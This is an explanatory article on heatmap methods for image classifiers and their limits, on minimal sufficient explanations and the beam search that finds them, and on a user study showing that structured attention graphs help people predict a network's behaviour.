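Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. It multiplies each input's change from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight path between them. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the scores are $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the point $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(4, 4)$ at $(2, 2)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. So $x_2$ seems more important at the first point and $x_1$ at the last, although the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at all three. This happens because the scores include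 gradients from the early part of the path, where $x_2$ had the larger weight.

The theorem formalises a conflict already visible in classifier A, between measuring how sensitive the output is to each patch and accounting for the whole output. The removal map measures sensitivity, and its scores add up to 0. The Shapley map accounts for the whole output of 1, but does not show that A needs only one of the two patches. The theorem does not deal specifically with alternatives and joint requirements, so the four-patch example is the more direct argument about them.

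Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar example. A bicycle remains recognisable if any single pixel of a wheel is missing, but is much harder to recognise without the whole wheel, so the wheel's importance cannot come from that of its individual pixels. They propose also scoring the network's internal units, many of which respond to groups of pixels. The full set of scores satisfies both properties, but FullGrad, the single picture that combines them, is again only an approximation.

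### The school bus

Li's group ran into this problem while developing I-GOS. They judged heatmaps with the deletion test and its opposite, the insertion test, in which confidence should rise quickly as the most important pixels are added to the baseline. If a decision depends on one region, the two results should roughly mirror each other.

For some images, the insertion and deletion tests gave results that seemed to conflict. In a photograph of a school bus, a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the bus with high confidence, but confidence also stayed high when that patch was removed from the full photograph. The insertion test alone would suggest that the heatmap had found the basis of the decision, and the deletion test alone that it had failed. The two results are compatible if the rest of the bus contains another sufficient region, as with classifier A.

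Li describes the school bus as a hint that an image can have multiple explanations. This led the group to search for them systematically on a coarse grid, and they found more than one for about 30% of ImageNet images. He adds that it would be naive to assume that a network needs one particular part of an object to recognise it.

The group had run into a related problem in earlier work that explained whole classes instead of single images. A small extra network reduced the activity of a classifier's layer to a few features, each meant to represent one visual concept. When some images of a class contained sign A and others contained sign B, and either was enough for the classification, training could merge them into a single feature meaning "A or B". This happened with downy woodpeckers, where one feature responded to the red spot on males' heads but to a different area on females, which lack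 the spot. The merged feature predicted the classifier's output well but did not correspond to any one thing a person could point to.

### Other reasons why explanations differ

Different explanations of one decision may come from disagreement between the explanation methods rather than from several sufficient regions in the image. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one positive prediction by a network that detects diabetes from medical data. Plain gradients ranked a score for family history highest. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked glucose highest and treated body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while two other methods treated it as evidence for diabetes. The network and the patient were the same, so the disagreement came from the methods. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation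 below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Differences can also come from the choice of model. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many networks that are about equally accurate but use different evidence. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 models while varying the initial weights, the order of the training data or the random switching-off of units. Their image experiments used a small convolutional network and two standard datasets of small images.

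Researchers compared heatmaps from pairs of models that predicted the same class for the same input, and found signs that models with similar accuracy may rely on different features. Heatmaps did not necessarily agree less when the set of similarly accurate models was larger. These comparisons are harder to interpret when images contain alternatives, because two networks could accept either of the same two regions while their heatmaps emphasise different ones.

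The goldfinch and school bus examples differ from both of these cases because they concern a single trained network's outputs for particular masked pictures. Choosing a better heatmap method or settling on one network would not remove the alternative regions, because they are part of how that network responds to the image. The choice of baseline still matters, since a region that is sufficient against a blurred background may not be sufficient against a black one.

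### Networks for which one map is exact

The case for a single map is strong when a classifier simply adds up evidence from separate places, because a map of the contributions then accounts for the whole class score. If hidden patches contribute nothing, a reader can predict the score after hiding any set of patches by subtracting their contributions.

Brendel and Bethge built such a classifier, called BagNet, by modifying the convolutional network ResNet-50. BagNet computes evidence for every class separately from each small square of the image, then averages the evidence over all squares to get the raw class scores. For changes $\delta_i$ to parts of an image $x$ that are far enough apart, the effects on the class score $\ell$ add up exactly:

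$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet test images when it used squares of 33 by 33 pixels. It did so for 80.5% with squares of 17 by 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The exact maps showed that BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up. But this simple design ignores how parts fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a real bicycle.

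Even for BagNet, the map is exact only for the raw score. Suppose that two patches each add 10 to the goldfinch score and that the other 999 classes stay at 0. After softmax, confidence in "goldfinch" is nearly 1 with both patches, 0.96 with one and 0.001 with neither, so the patches are alternatives. If each patch adds only 5, confidence is 0.96 with both but 0.13 with one, so a confident answer requires both. After rescaling, the two maps look the same. A reader could tell the cases apart from the actual numbers and the other classes' scores, but a coloured overlay shows neither. Similarly, two parts of the school bus may each add more than enough to the score for a confident answer, without any interaction between them.

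B-cos networks extend exact maps to classifiers whose layers combine information from the whole picture. An ordinary unit in a network computes $w \cdot x$, the sum of its inputs multiplied by its weights. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace this with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w} \cdot x \; |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

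where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a fixed number. The cosine factor makes the output small unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble useful patterns in the images. For any given image, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and all these matrices combine into one:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Multiplying the weights in one class's row of $W(x)$ by the pixel values gives each pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up to the class score. Böhle and colleagues leave out bias terms so that the contributions account for the whole score. Their best models exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

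The matrix depends on the image, however, so exact contributions for the full image may not predict what happens after masking. Consider a unit with $B = 2$ and equal weights on two inputs. For the input $(1,1)$, its output is 1.41, with contributions of 0.71 each. Subtracting one contribution gives a predicted output of 0.71 for $(1,0)$, but the actual output is 0.5, because $(1,0)$ aligns less well with the weights than $(1,1)$ does.

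*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) presents a similar design for transformers, the Hindered Transformer, in which image patches never exchange information through attention. Only the classification token draws on them, and its final state is a sum of their contributions. The larger version reached 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% and 83.6% for two ordinary transformers of the same class. On the insertion test with a black baseline, the network's own maps scored 0.57, while Grad-CAM and an adapted form of rollout scored 0.49 and 0.40 on the same network.

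Hiding a square still changes the attention weights of the others, because the weights in each head must add up to 1. As with B-cos networks, the sum is exact for the full image but does not reliably predict the output for masked ones. Jeanneret and colleagues found that adding a convolutional layer to merge neighbouring squares raised the accuracy of a smaller version from 65.6% to 75.9%. Merging makes the maps less exact, but the large gain suggests that combinations of nearby regions help recognition.

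Medical image classifiers may need less of this mixing. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that scores squares of 64 by 64 pixels independently and averages the scores. It matched EfficientNetV2-S, a convolutional network that uses the whole image, on every condition except pneumonia. *SAP-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer for medical images that also splits the class score into one term per patch, but only at its last layer. By then the patches have exchanged information, so each term can be traced only approximately to a place in the original image.

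A map can be exact and still not show what the network detected at each location. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to ordinary B-cos maps. Their model splits a class score into contributions from learned concepts and traces each concept back to pixels, so each concept has its own map. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

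### What a single map is good for

Many users of heatmaps only want to know where to look. If A and B received a full grid of 49 patches but used only two, the Shapley map would give ½ to each of those two and 0 to the rest. It would correctly show where the evidence is, though not how the patches combine. Grad-CAM quickly gives a rough ranking of this kind, whereas testing combinations of patches requires many runs of the classifier.

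A heatmap can also expose a serious fault. Heatmaps from iGOS++, a version of I-GOS, revealed that a network was diagnosing COVID-19 from characters printed on chest X-rays. According to Li, I-GOS masks tended to break up important features without covering them completely, especially at fine resolutions. iGOS++ also rewards a mask if the marked area alone keeps the network's confidence high, which raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at the finer resolutions.

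The network had trained on more than 10,000 images, and after researchers removed the characters from the data, classifiers performed substantially better on new images. One map was enough to raise the suspicion, because a network that can reach a diagnosis from a character alone is already faulty. The researchers' test picture had a blurred chest and a visible character. To find out whether the chest alone would have led to the same diagnosis, they would have needed a picture with a sharp chest and no character.

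## Minimal sufficient explanations: definition, search and how many there are

One masked image is enough to test whether a single region, such as the chest in an X-ray, is sufficient for a classifier's decision, but finding every such region requires an exact definition of "sufficient" and a search through many masked images.

### The definition

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Attention Graphs for Understanding Deep Image Classifications*, an early version of *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for sets of patches that are enough for a decision and contain nothing superfluous. Let $f_c(N)$ be the confidence in class $c$ when only the patches in the set $N$ are visible and the baseline fills the rest. The set $N$ is a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSE, if

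$$\frac{f_c(N)}{f_c(I)} \ge 0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{f_c(n)}{f_c(I)} < 0.9 \ \text{ for every smaller set } n \text{ inside } N$$

The fraction is the confidence ratio, the confidence on the masked image divided by the confidence on the full image. If a network's confidence in "goldfinch" is 0.80 for the full photograph, a set of patches has to reach 0.72. The ratio can exceed 1, because masking may also hide evidence for other classes. (The abbreviation has nothing to do with mean squared error.)

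An MSE is minimal in the sense that no smaller set of patches inside it reaches the threshold, but it need not be the smallest MSE for the image. The same photograph can have one MSE of three patches around a bird's head and another of nine patches across its body and tail.

Checking this can take many runs of the classifier, since a set of ten patches contains 1,022 smaller non-empty sets. Ten tests, each with one patch removed, are enough if the classifier is monotone, meaning that its confidence never falls when more of the picture becomes visible. If all ten fail, every smaller set must fail too. Shitole and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat image classifiers as monotone, but acknowledge a few exceptions.

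The threshold of 0.9 is a convention, and changing it can change the number of MSEs for the same classifier. In the earlier example where each of two patches adds 10 to the goldfinch score, confidence is nearly 1 with both patches and 0.96 with one. Each patch is therefore an MSE by itself at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.97 the only MSE contains both patches.

Because the threshold is relative, a set can qualify even when another class has a higher probability. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) raise this objection in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*.

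### MSEs as a logical formula

Within one MSE, the classifier needs every patch to reach the threshold, which corresponds to a logical AND. Any one MSE is enough, so the MSEs together form an OR. Classifier D from the four-patch example, which needs the head and tail of the same bird, has two MSEs:

$$(\text{left head} \wedge \text{left tail}) \vee (\text{right head} \wedge \text{right tail})$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Classifier E, which needs both heads or both tails, also has two MSEs, but they pair the patches differently. The two classifiers can therefore be distinguished by their MSEs, even though every single-patch heatmap was identical for both. MSEs also distinguish A, where either of two patches is enough, from B, which requires both.

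However, the lists do not distinguish B from C, whose output rises by ½ for each visible patch, because both classifiers have a single MSE containing the two patches. To tell the classifiers apart, a reader also needs to know how much confidence remains when one patch is missing.

Such a formula is called a monotone disjunctive normal form. It contains no "not", so it cannot represent a patch that lowers confidence. Suppose three patches are enough for "goldfinch" and a cat is elsewhere in the photograph. Revealing the cat may lower the confidence in "goldfinch" below the threshold, but the formula would still predict a confident "goldfinch" because all three patches are visible.

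Finding the complete formula is hard even for a perfectly monotone classifier. Shitole and colleagues cite a result from learning theory that rules out any general method whose number of yes-or-no tests grows only polynomially with the number of patches. There may also be far too many MSEs to list. Chockler and colleagues use Sperner's theorem, which limits how many sets a collection can have if none of them contains another. For $n$ patches, the maximum is

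$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

With 49 patches, the maximum is about 63 trillion MSEs. A classifier that accepts any picture with at least 24 green patches reaches this maximum on an entirely green picture, because every choice of 24 patches is then an MSE. Chockler and colleagues also prove that finding another explanation is no easier, in the worst case, than finding the first. Practical methods therefore search for some of the MSEs and cannot guarantee that they have found them all.

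### Two forerunners

The idea of explaining a decision by a sufficient part of the input is older than the MSE. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a decision with a rule of the form "if these features are present, the prediction is almost always the same". For an input $x$ with prediction $f(x)$, a rule $A$ is an anchor if

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\right] \ge 0.95$$

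$z$ is a randomly altered version of the input that still satisfies the rule, and $D$ is the distribution of such alterations. The left-hand side is the share of these versions that get the same prediction as the input. For images, the features are superpixels, irregular regions of similar neighbouring pixels. The method keeps the superpixels named in the rule and covers the rest with part of another picture.

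Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a photograph that Inception-V3, a convolutional network, classified as a beagle. The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when these parts were combined with other pictures, including some that placed them under water, in the sky or on a human body. An MSE, by contrast, usually depends on a single baseline, so it is weaker evidence that the rest of the picture does not matter.

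To build an anchor, the algorithm starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the feature that seems to make the rule most reliable, based on a sample of altered inputs. If several rules qualify, it chooses the one that applies to the largest share of altered inputs. Anchors is designed to find one good rule for a prediction, although the early paper by Shitole and colleagues describes it as learning multiple rules.

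*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur) distinguishes baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficient reasons. An MSE is a baseline sufficient reason because a fixed filler replaces everything outside it. An anchor is probabilistic because it allows a small share of exceptions. A robust sufficient reason has to hold whatever replaces the rest of the input.

The closer forerunner is the sufficient input subset from *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). It is a minimal set of features that keeps the output at or above a fixed threshold $\tau$ when average values replace all the other features. The method already returns several subsets for one decision. In one example, it found three separate groups of words in a beer review, each enough for a network to predict a positive opinion of the aroma. Carter and colleagues had already applied the method to images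 as well as to text and DNA, although Chockler and colleagues call the method of Shitole and colleagues the only earlier one that computes multiple explanations for image classifiers.

Their procedure, called backward selection, starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, each time choosing the feature whose removal lowers the output least. Once none remain, it puts them back, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches $\tau$. The features it has put back form the first subset. The procedure sets them aside and repeats the search on the rest, stopping when the features left can no longer bring the output to $\tau$. On a grid of 49 patches, the first pass would need $49 + 48 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}225$ runs of the classifier.

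Carter and colleagues advise against stopping as soon as removing a feature takes the output below $\tau$, because the output can rise above $\tau$ again as more features are removed. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.9 and the output is 0.97 with five features left, 0.88 with four, 0.93 with three, 0.91 with two and 0.20 with one. Stopping at the first output below $\tau$ would return five features, although two are enough.

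Carter and colleagues prove that no single feature can be dropped from a subset found in this way. At each size, the procedure tries every single removal and chooses the one that leaves the output highest. If that removal takes the output below $\tau$, so do all the others. When a classifier is not monotone, removing two features together may still leave a sufficient set, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than the second condition in the definition of an MSE.

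No two of the subsets share a feature, which keeps the list short but leaves out some alternatives. For example, if any two of three patches are enough, there are three MSEs, and any two of them share a patch. Backward selection would return one MSE and stop, because the remaining patch is not enough on its own. Shitole and colleagues' advance is therefore to search for overlapping sets as well, and to count the sets across many ordinary photographs.

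### The exhaustive search

Shitole and colleagues use two searches that both start from an ordinary heatmap. For the exhaustive search, they average the heatmap's scores within each of the 49 patches and keep the ten patches with the highest averages. They then test combinations of these ten to find those that satisfy the definition. Ten patches have only 1,023 non-empty subsets, far fewer than all 49 have.

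Every subset of a candidate also contains only top-ten patches, so the search can check minimality directly. But it cannot find any MSE that includes one of the other 39 patches. If a heatmap's ten highest scores are all on one part of a bird, the search will never test a sufficient region elsewhere.

The early version tested only sets of up to three patches from the top 20. That makes 1,350 combinations, a similar amount of work. The search could cover more of the image, but it missed any MSE larger than about 6% of the image.

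### The beam search

A beam search builds sets one patch at a time and keeps only a short list of the most promising ones. The length of the list is the beam width $w$. Shitole and colleagues tried widths from 3 to 15. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the $w$ patches that the heatmap ranks highest, each as a separate set.
2. For each set, try 15 possible additions and run the classifier on every enlarged set.
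3. Keep the $w$ enlarged sets with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat the additions until the sets reach the threshold.

One round takes at most 45 runs of the classifier for a beam width of 3 and 225 for a width of 15. Building a set of ten patches takes nine rounds of additions, so the full search takes at most about 400 runs for the smaller width and 2,000 for the larger. Unlike the exhaustive search, the beam search can add patches outside the heatmap's top ten.

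A small invented example shows how the search can go wrong. A picture has six patches, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the top row and $d$, $e$ and $f$ in the bottom row. Confidence is 1.00 for the full picture, so a set of patches needs a confidence of at least 0.90 to be sufficient. The heatmap ranks $a$ and $b$ highest, the beam width is 2, and the grid is small enough for the search to try adding each remaining patch at every step.

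| Round | Confidence for each set tested | Sets kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 0.30, b 0.25 | a, b |
| 2 | ab 0.55, ac 0.35, ad 0.60, ae 0.32, af 0.31, bc 0.28, bd 0.40, be 0.45, bf 0.27 | ad, ab |
| 3 | abc 0.92, abd 0.80, abe 0.70, abf 0.60, acd 0.62, ade 0.95, adf 0.65 | ade, abc |

Both sets kept in round 3 pass the threshold, and the search stops after 18 runs. The set $abc$ is an MSE, since all its smaller subsets have a confidence of 0.55 or less. Suppose that $de$ has a confidence of 0.91, while $d$ and $e$ alone have 0.10 each. Then $ade$ is not minimal, because $a$ is not needed. The search never tested $de$, because every set it built started from $a$ or $b$.

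Stopping at the first crossing shows that the previous set in the chain was too small, but not that every patch added earlier is still needed. Testing $ade$ with each patch removed in turn would reveal the problem in three more runs. If the classifier is monotone, any sufficient set that passes this check is minimal.

The search can also miss an MSE. Suppose $cf$ has a confidence of 0.93. Neither $c$ nor $f$ ranked high enough to start a set, and $ac$, $af$, $bc$ and $bf$ were too weak to stay on the list after round 2, so the search never tested a set containing both $c$ and $f$. A wider beam would help, but it would require testing more sets.

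Carter and colleagues prefer backward selection for a related reason. A search that adds patches greedily has little to guide it when patches raise the output only in combination. With classifier D, no single patch raises the output, so the first choice is arbitrary. The beam search reduces this problem by keeping several sets at once, but does not eliminate it. Backward selection starts with all the patches visible, so it can discard one bird while keeping the other intact.

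The heatmap can also cause errors, because it may give low scores to a region that is sufficient only when the rest of the image is hidden. The search is then unlikely to start from that region. Trying only 15 additions per set also leaves many untested, and Chockler and colleagues describe the method as reducing the search space at random.

### How much of a picture is enough

Shitole and colleagues ran the searches on a VGG network and the ImageNet validation images. For about 80% of the images, the beam search found an MSE of at most ten patches, or roughly 20% of the picture. When they instead took the patches that Grad-CAM or I-GOS ranked highest, ten patches were enough for only about 50% of the images.

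The 80% figure is probably conservative. Every sufficient set, even one with superfluous patches, contains at least one MSE, so a better search could only find smaller sets. But the result depends on the baseline. The main experiments used a black baseline, and with a blurred one the same number of patches explained more images.

The experiment shows that search is better than heatmaps at finding compact sufficient regions on a coarse grid, but it does not show that the heatmaps marked unimportant patches. A beam search runs the classifier on hundreds of sets of patches and selects those with high confidence, while a heatmap provides one ranking that was not necessarily designed to find the smallest sufficient region. That ranking can also look worse than it is when an image has several sufficient regions. If two separate regions of five patches are each sufficient, a heatmap that marks both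 may alternate between them in its ranking. Its top five patches would then include three from one region and two from the other, and completing either region could take nine patches.

Li uses the term "locality assumption" for the idea that a network can classify an image without using all of it, and concludes that this holds for about 80% of ImageNet images. For the other 20%, the search found no sufficient set of ten or fewer patches. The decision may depend on evidence spread over more of the image, or the search may have missed a compact region.

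Shitole and colleagues also tested ResNet-50. Compared with VGG, the beam search was slightly less successful at finding small MSEs.

The searches are slower than heatmaps but practical for single images. The researchers timed them on 100 images, using one Tesla V100 graphics processor:

| Method | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.1 seconds |
| I-GOS | 5.0 seconds |
| Exhaustive search over ten patches | 9.7 seconds |
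| Beam search, width 3 | 11.3 seconds |
| Beam search, width 5 | 14.6 seconds |
| Beam search, width 10 | 20.7 seconds |
| Beam search, width 15 | 27.8 seconds |

Times varied greatly between images at the larger widths. For a width of 15, the standard deviation was about 25 seconds, almost as large as the mean.

### How many MSEs an image has

The number of MSEs an image has depends on when two MSEs count as different. Suppose a classifier needs any two of four patches. Each of the six possible pairs is then an MSE, but at most two of them can be disjoint. If two MSEs may share one patch, all six count.

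Six overlapping pairs are also weaker evidence of separate alternatives than two disjoint regions. A classifier that only adds up evidence and needs a certain total could produce the six pairs, because any patch could replace any other. The number of disjoint MSEs is therefore more relevant to the claim that a picture contains several separate regions, each enough for the same decision.

Shitole and colleagues report both kinds of count:

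| Network and beam width | Mean, no shared patches | Most common number | Mean, up to one shared patch | Most common number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, width 3 | 1.72 | 1 | 4.18 | 2 |
| VGG, width 15 | 1.87 | 2 | 4.51 | 3 |
| ResNet-50, width 3 | 1.66 | 1 | 3.27 | 1 |
| ResNet-50, width 15 | 1.73 | 1 | 3.41 | 1 |

The paper's conclusion rounds the results for VGG with a width of 15 to "an average of 2 explanations per image" when explanations cannot overlap and 5 when they can share at most one patch. A reader could easily infer from the first figure that a typical ImageNet picture has two separate sufficient regions.

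Another table in the same paper contradicts this. It lists 79% of images as having exactly one MSE, which would make the most common number 1, not 2. The reported mean of 1.87 and variance of 1.01 do not fit that share either. For the mean to be 1.87, the other 21% of images would have to average more than five MSEs each, and the variance would then be at least 2.8. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

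According to the paper, a beam search of width $w$ yields at most $w$ MSEs, yet a width of 3 produced an average of 4.18 when one shared patch was allowed. The researchers may have combined results from several runs or rounds, but the paper does not describe doing so.

Li's later summary is closer to the table with 79%. It gives about 30% of images with more than one MSE, but allows MSEs to overlap by one patch. Allowing overlap can only increase the count, so 21% without overlap and 30% with it could both be correct. But Li's figure also conflicts with the table of means, because if about 70% of images had no more than one MSE, the most common number for VGG could not be 3. The size of the experiment also differs, with 50,000 images in the paper and 5,000 in the summary.

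A separate test supports the lower figures. When Chockler and colleagues reran the search on ResNet-50 without allowing overlap, about 30% of the images for which it found an MSE had more than one, and the mean was about 1.5 per image. Roughly a fifth to a third of ImageNet images probably have more than one separate sufficient region on these networks, but the evidence does not support the claim that most do.

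Search errors are unlikely to have inflated the counts of non-overlapping MSEs, because if two disjoint sets both pass the threshold, each contains at least one MSE, and those MSEs are also disjoint. Superfluous patches can lower the count, however. In the six-patch example, the search returned $abc$ and $ade$, which share $a$, so only one of them would count. The true MSEs, $abc$ and $de$, are disjoint, so the correct count is two. When sets may share one patch, overcounting is also possible, but only if the shared patch is sufficient on its own.

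Counts from different studies are not directly comparable. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, found an average of 6.93 MSEs per image for VGG19 and 6.76 for ResNet-50, using a beam width of 5 and a blurred baseline. These averages are several times those for disjoint sets, and much of the difference is probably due to a looser limit on overlap.

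Even within one study, a difference between networks may come partly from the search. Shitole and colleagues found fewer MSEs on average for ResNet-50 than for VGG, and suggested that the heatmaps guiding the search may be the reason. To test this, researchers could start the search for each network from the same patches, or from randomly chosen ones, and see whether the difference remains.

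## Structured attention graphs and what people learn from them

A structured attention graph (SAG) shows a few different MSEs and how much confidence remains when some of their patches are hidden. The MSEs are at the top of the diagram, and below them are smaller sets of the same patches, each with the classifier's confidence when only that set is visible. Classifiers B and C have the same two-patch MSE, but B's graph would show a confidence of 0 for each single patch, while C's would show ½.

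### Building a graph

The searches often find many MSEs that share most of their patches. To avoid overwhelming the reader, Shitole and colleagues display only three and try to make them overlap as little as possible. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of MSEs from the search, the ideal choice is

$$\underset{X \subseteq \mathcal{C},\; |X| = 3}{\arg\min} \;\; \max_{N_i, N_j \in X,\; i \neq j} |N_i \cap N_j|$$

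For each possible trio $X$, this formula counts the patches shared by each pair of MSEs and takes the largest count. The best trio has the smallest result.

In practice they use a greedy algorithm. It starts with one MSE, then twice adds the candidate that overlaps least with those already chosen. The choice of the first MSE can affect how much the final three overlap. Suppose there are four candidates: a pair of patches on a bird's head, a pair on its wing, a pair on its tail, and a mixed pair made up of one of the head patches and one of the wing patches. If the algorithm starts with the mixed pair, it adds the tail pair next, and then has to add the head pair or the wing pair, each of which shares a patch with the mixed pair. The head, wing and tail pairs would have had no overlap.

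The rule favours MSEs that differ from each other, so the three shown may not be typical of the full list. It also compares MSEs only by the patches they share, so two MSEs on neighbouring parts of the same wing count as completely different if they share no patch.

Once the program has three MSEs, it deletes each patch from them in turn, runs the classifier on the remaining patches, and adds this smaller set to the graph with the classifier's confidence. It then repeats this with each smaller set. It shows sets with confidence below 40% but deletes nothing further from them, which keeps the graph readable.

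The invented six-patch picture from the search example has three MSEs: $abc$, $de$ and $cf$. If $c$ alone has a confidence of 0.15 and $f$ alone 0.20, its graph contains these sets:

| MSE | After deleting one patch | After deleting two |
|---|---|---|
| abc 0.92 | ab 0.55, ac 0.35, bc 0.28 | a 0.30, b 0.25 |
| de 0.91 | d 0.10, e 0.10 | |
| cf 0.93 | c 0.15, f 0.20 | |

Of the smaller sets after the first deletion, only $ab$ has a confidence above 0.40, so the program divides only $ab$ further.

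Deleting $c$ from $abc$ lowers confidence by 0.37, but deleting it from $cf$ lowers confidence by 0.73, so the patch's importance depends on which other patches are visible.

The deletions can also expose a mistake in the search. The beam search wrongly returned the set $ade$. A graph with $ade$ at the top would show $de$ below it at 0.91, so a reader could see that $a$ was unnecessary.

Graphs are easiest to read when the MSEs are small. Li describes the graphs as showing what happens after removing one or two patches, which produces six smaller sets for an MSE of three patches and 55 for an MSE of ten.

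Building a graph also takes longer than making a heatmap. Shitole and colleagues timed the whole process on a V100 processor and found a mean of 38.1 seconds per image with a beam width of 15 and 20.0 seconds with a width of 3. Grad-CAM took 3.7 seconds and I-GOS 5.4. For the widest beam, the standard deviation was about 43 seconds, so some images took far longer than the mean.

### A fence mistaken for a shopping cart

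One of the published graphs explains an error by a VGG network, which classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart. When only the patches showing a fence on the coast and the fence's reflection were visible, the network's confidence in "shopping cart" was more than 83%. Without the reflection, it was 52%. The patch with the reflection was not enough by itself. Shitole and colleagues conclude that the network mistook the fence for a shopping cart and used the reflection as further evidence.

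The graph shows that the fence alone can support the answer, though weakly, and that its reflection adds about 31 percentage points. A heatmap might have highlighted both regions, but a reader could only have guessed how they combine.

The graph does not show what about the fence resembles a cart. It could be the crossing bars, the outline, or the way the visible patches stand out against the black baseline. To find out, someone would have to alter the fence or change the baseline.

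A graph also doesn't directly show what would happen if someone hid the fence and left the rest of the photograph visible. Its numbers are all for small regions shown with the rest of the picture hidden. If every MSE shown included the fence, hiding the fence would remove part of each one, but the search could have missed a sufficient region without the fence, or the selection of three could have left one out.

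### The user study

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether the graphs improve simulatability, a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work through its explainable AI programme. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that the same programme defined simulatability in this way.

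The researchers randomly assigned 60 engineering students, aged 18 to 30, to one of three groups, which used SAGs, I-GOS heatmaps or Grad-CAM heatmaps. After a tutorial, each student saw ten ImageNet photographs with the network's classification of each. For each photograph, students compared two copies with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the network was more likely to classify the same way as the original. They then answered again with the explanation on the screen.

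In the notation used earlier, each question asks whether

$$f_c(N_1) > f_c(N_2)$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the visible patches in the two copies. Neither set appeared in the graph. The researchers asked for a comparison because people are poor at predicting exact numbers. Students in the SAG group could click on either copy to highlight the parts of the graph that had patches in common with it.

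| Explanation | Mean correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would give a mean of 5. If each group had 20 students, the 95% confidence interval for the SAG group runs from about 7.8 to 9.4, and those for both heatmap groups include 5. The differences between SAGs and each heatmap method were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

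According to Li, accuracy without any explanation averaged 57%. The students could therefore hardly tell which of two partly hidden pictures the network would recognise more easily. Both heatmap methods lowered accuracy slightly, though not significantly, perhaps because they drew attention to only one of several sufficient regions.

The students also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the heatmap groups, they were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the SAG group, they were more confident when right, which Shitole and colleagues take as a sign that graphs help people judge when to trust their own understanding. However, with a mean score of 8.6, the 20 students gave only about 28 wrong answers, so the estimate of their confidence when wrong is based on very little data.

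Students spent about 70% more time on questions when they had a SAG than when they had a heatmap. They spent no more time with a heatmap than with no explanation.

### Which parts of the graph helped

Another 40 students tested two reduced versions. One group saw the full graph but could not click to highlight matching parts. The other could click but saw only the three MSEs, without the smaller sets below them. Both groups scored significantly lower than the group with the complete version.

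The graph without clicking still did significantly better than I-GOS (p = 0.0012) and Grad-CAM (p = 0.0004). Shitole and colleagues do not report this comparison for the version with only the MSEs, so their study does not establish that seeing several sufficient regions, the most direct alternative to a single heatmap, is enough to help people. The confidence values for smaller sets may account for much of the benefit.

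Li reports that an earlier version of the display did not improve people's performance, and that they spent 140% more time with it than without an explanation. They spent much of that time matching the patches in a question with those in the graph. After the researchers added interactive arrows that pointed to similar images in the graph, response times fell by about 30% and accuracy rose from 66% to 86%.

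The graph without clicking beat both heatmaps, even though the earlier display failed. These results are compatible if heatmaps slightly reduce accuracy, because a display can then do better than heatmaps without clearly doing better than no explanation.

Changing the interface thus made a difference of 20 percentage points, although the screen showed much the same information. The heatmap groups had no similar help. A fairer comparison might have given them a button that summed the heatmap's scores over the visible patches in each copy.

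The SAG and heatmap conditions differed in several ways. SAGs showed more regions, gave the network's actual confidence for masked pictures and had a tool for finding relevant masked pictures. A graph of one MSE and its smaller sets would have tested whether the confidence values help without the alternative MSEs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study designed to isolate a single property. Its participants predict how a simulated AI classifies time-series plots, using heatmaps that look alike but overlap with the truly relevant part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. A similar experiment on SAGs could keep the display the same and vary only the number of MSEs.

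### How far the result generalises

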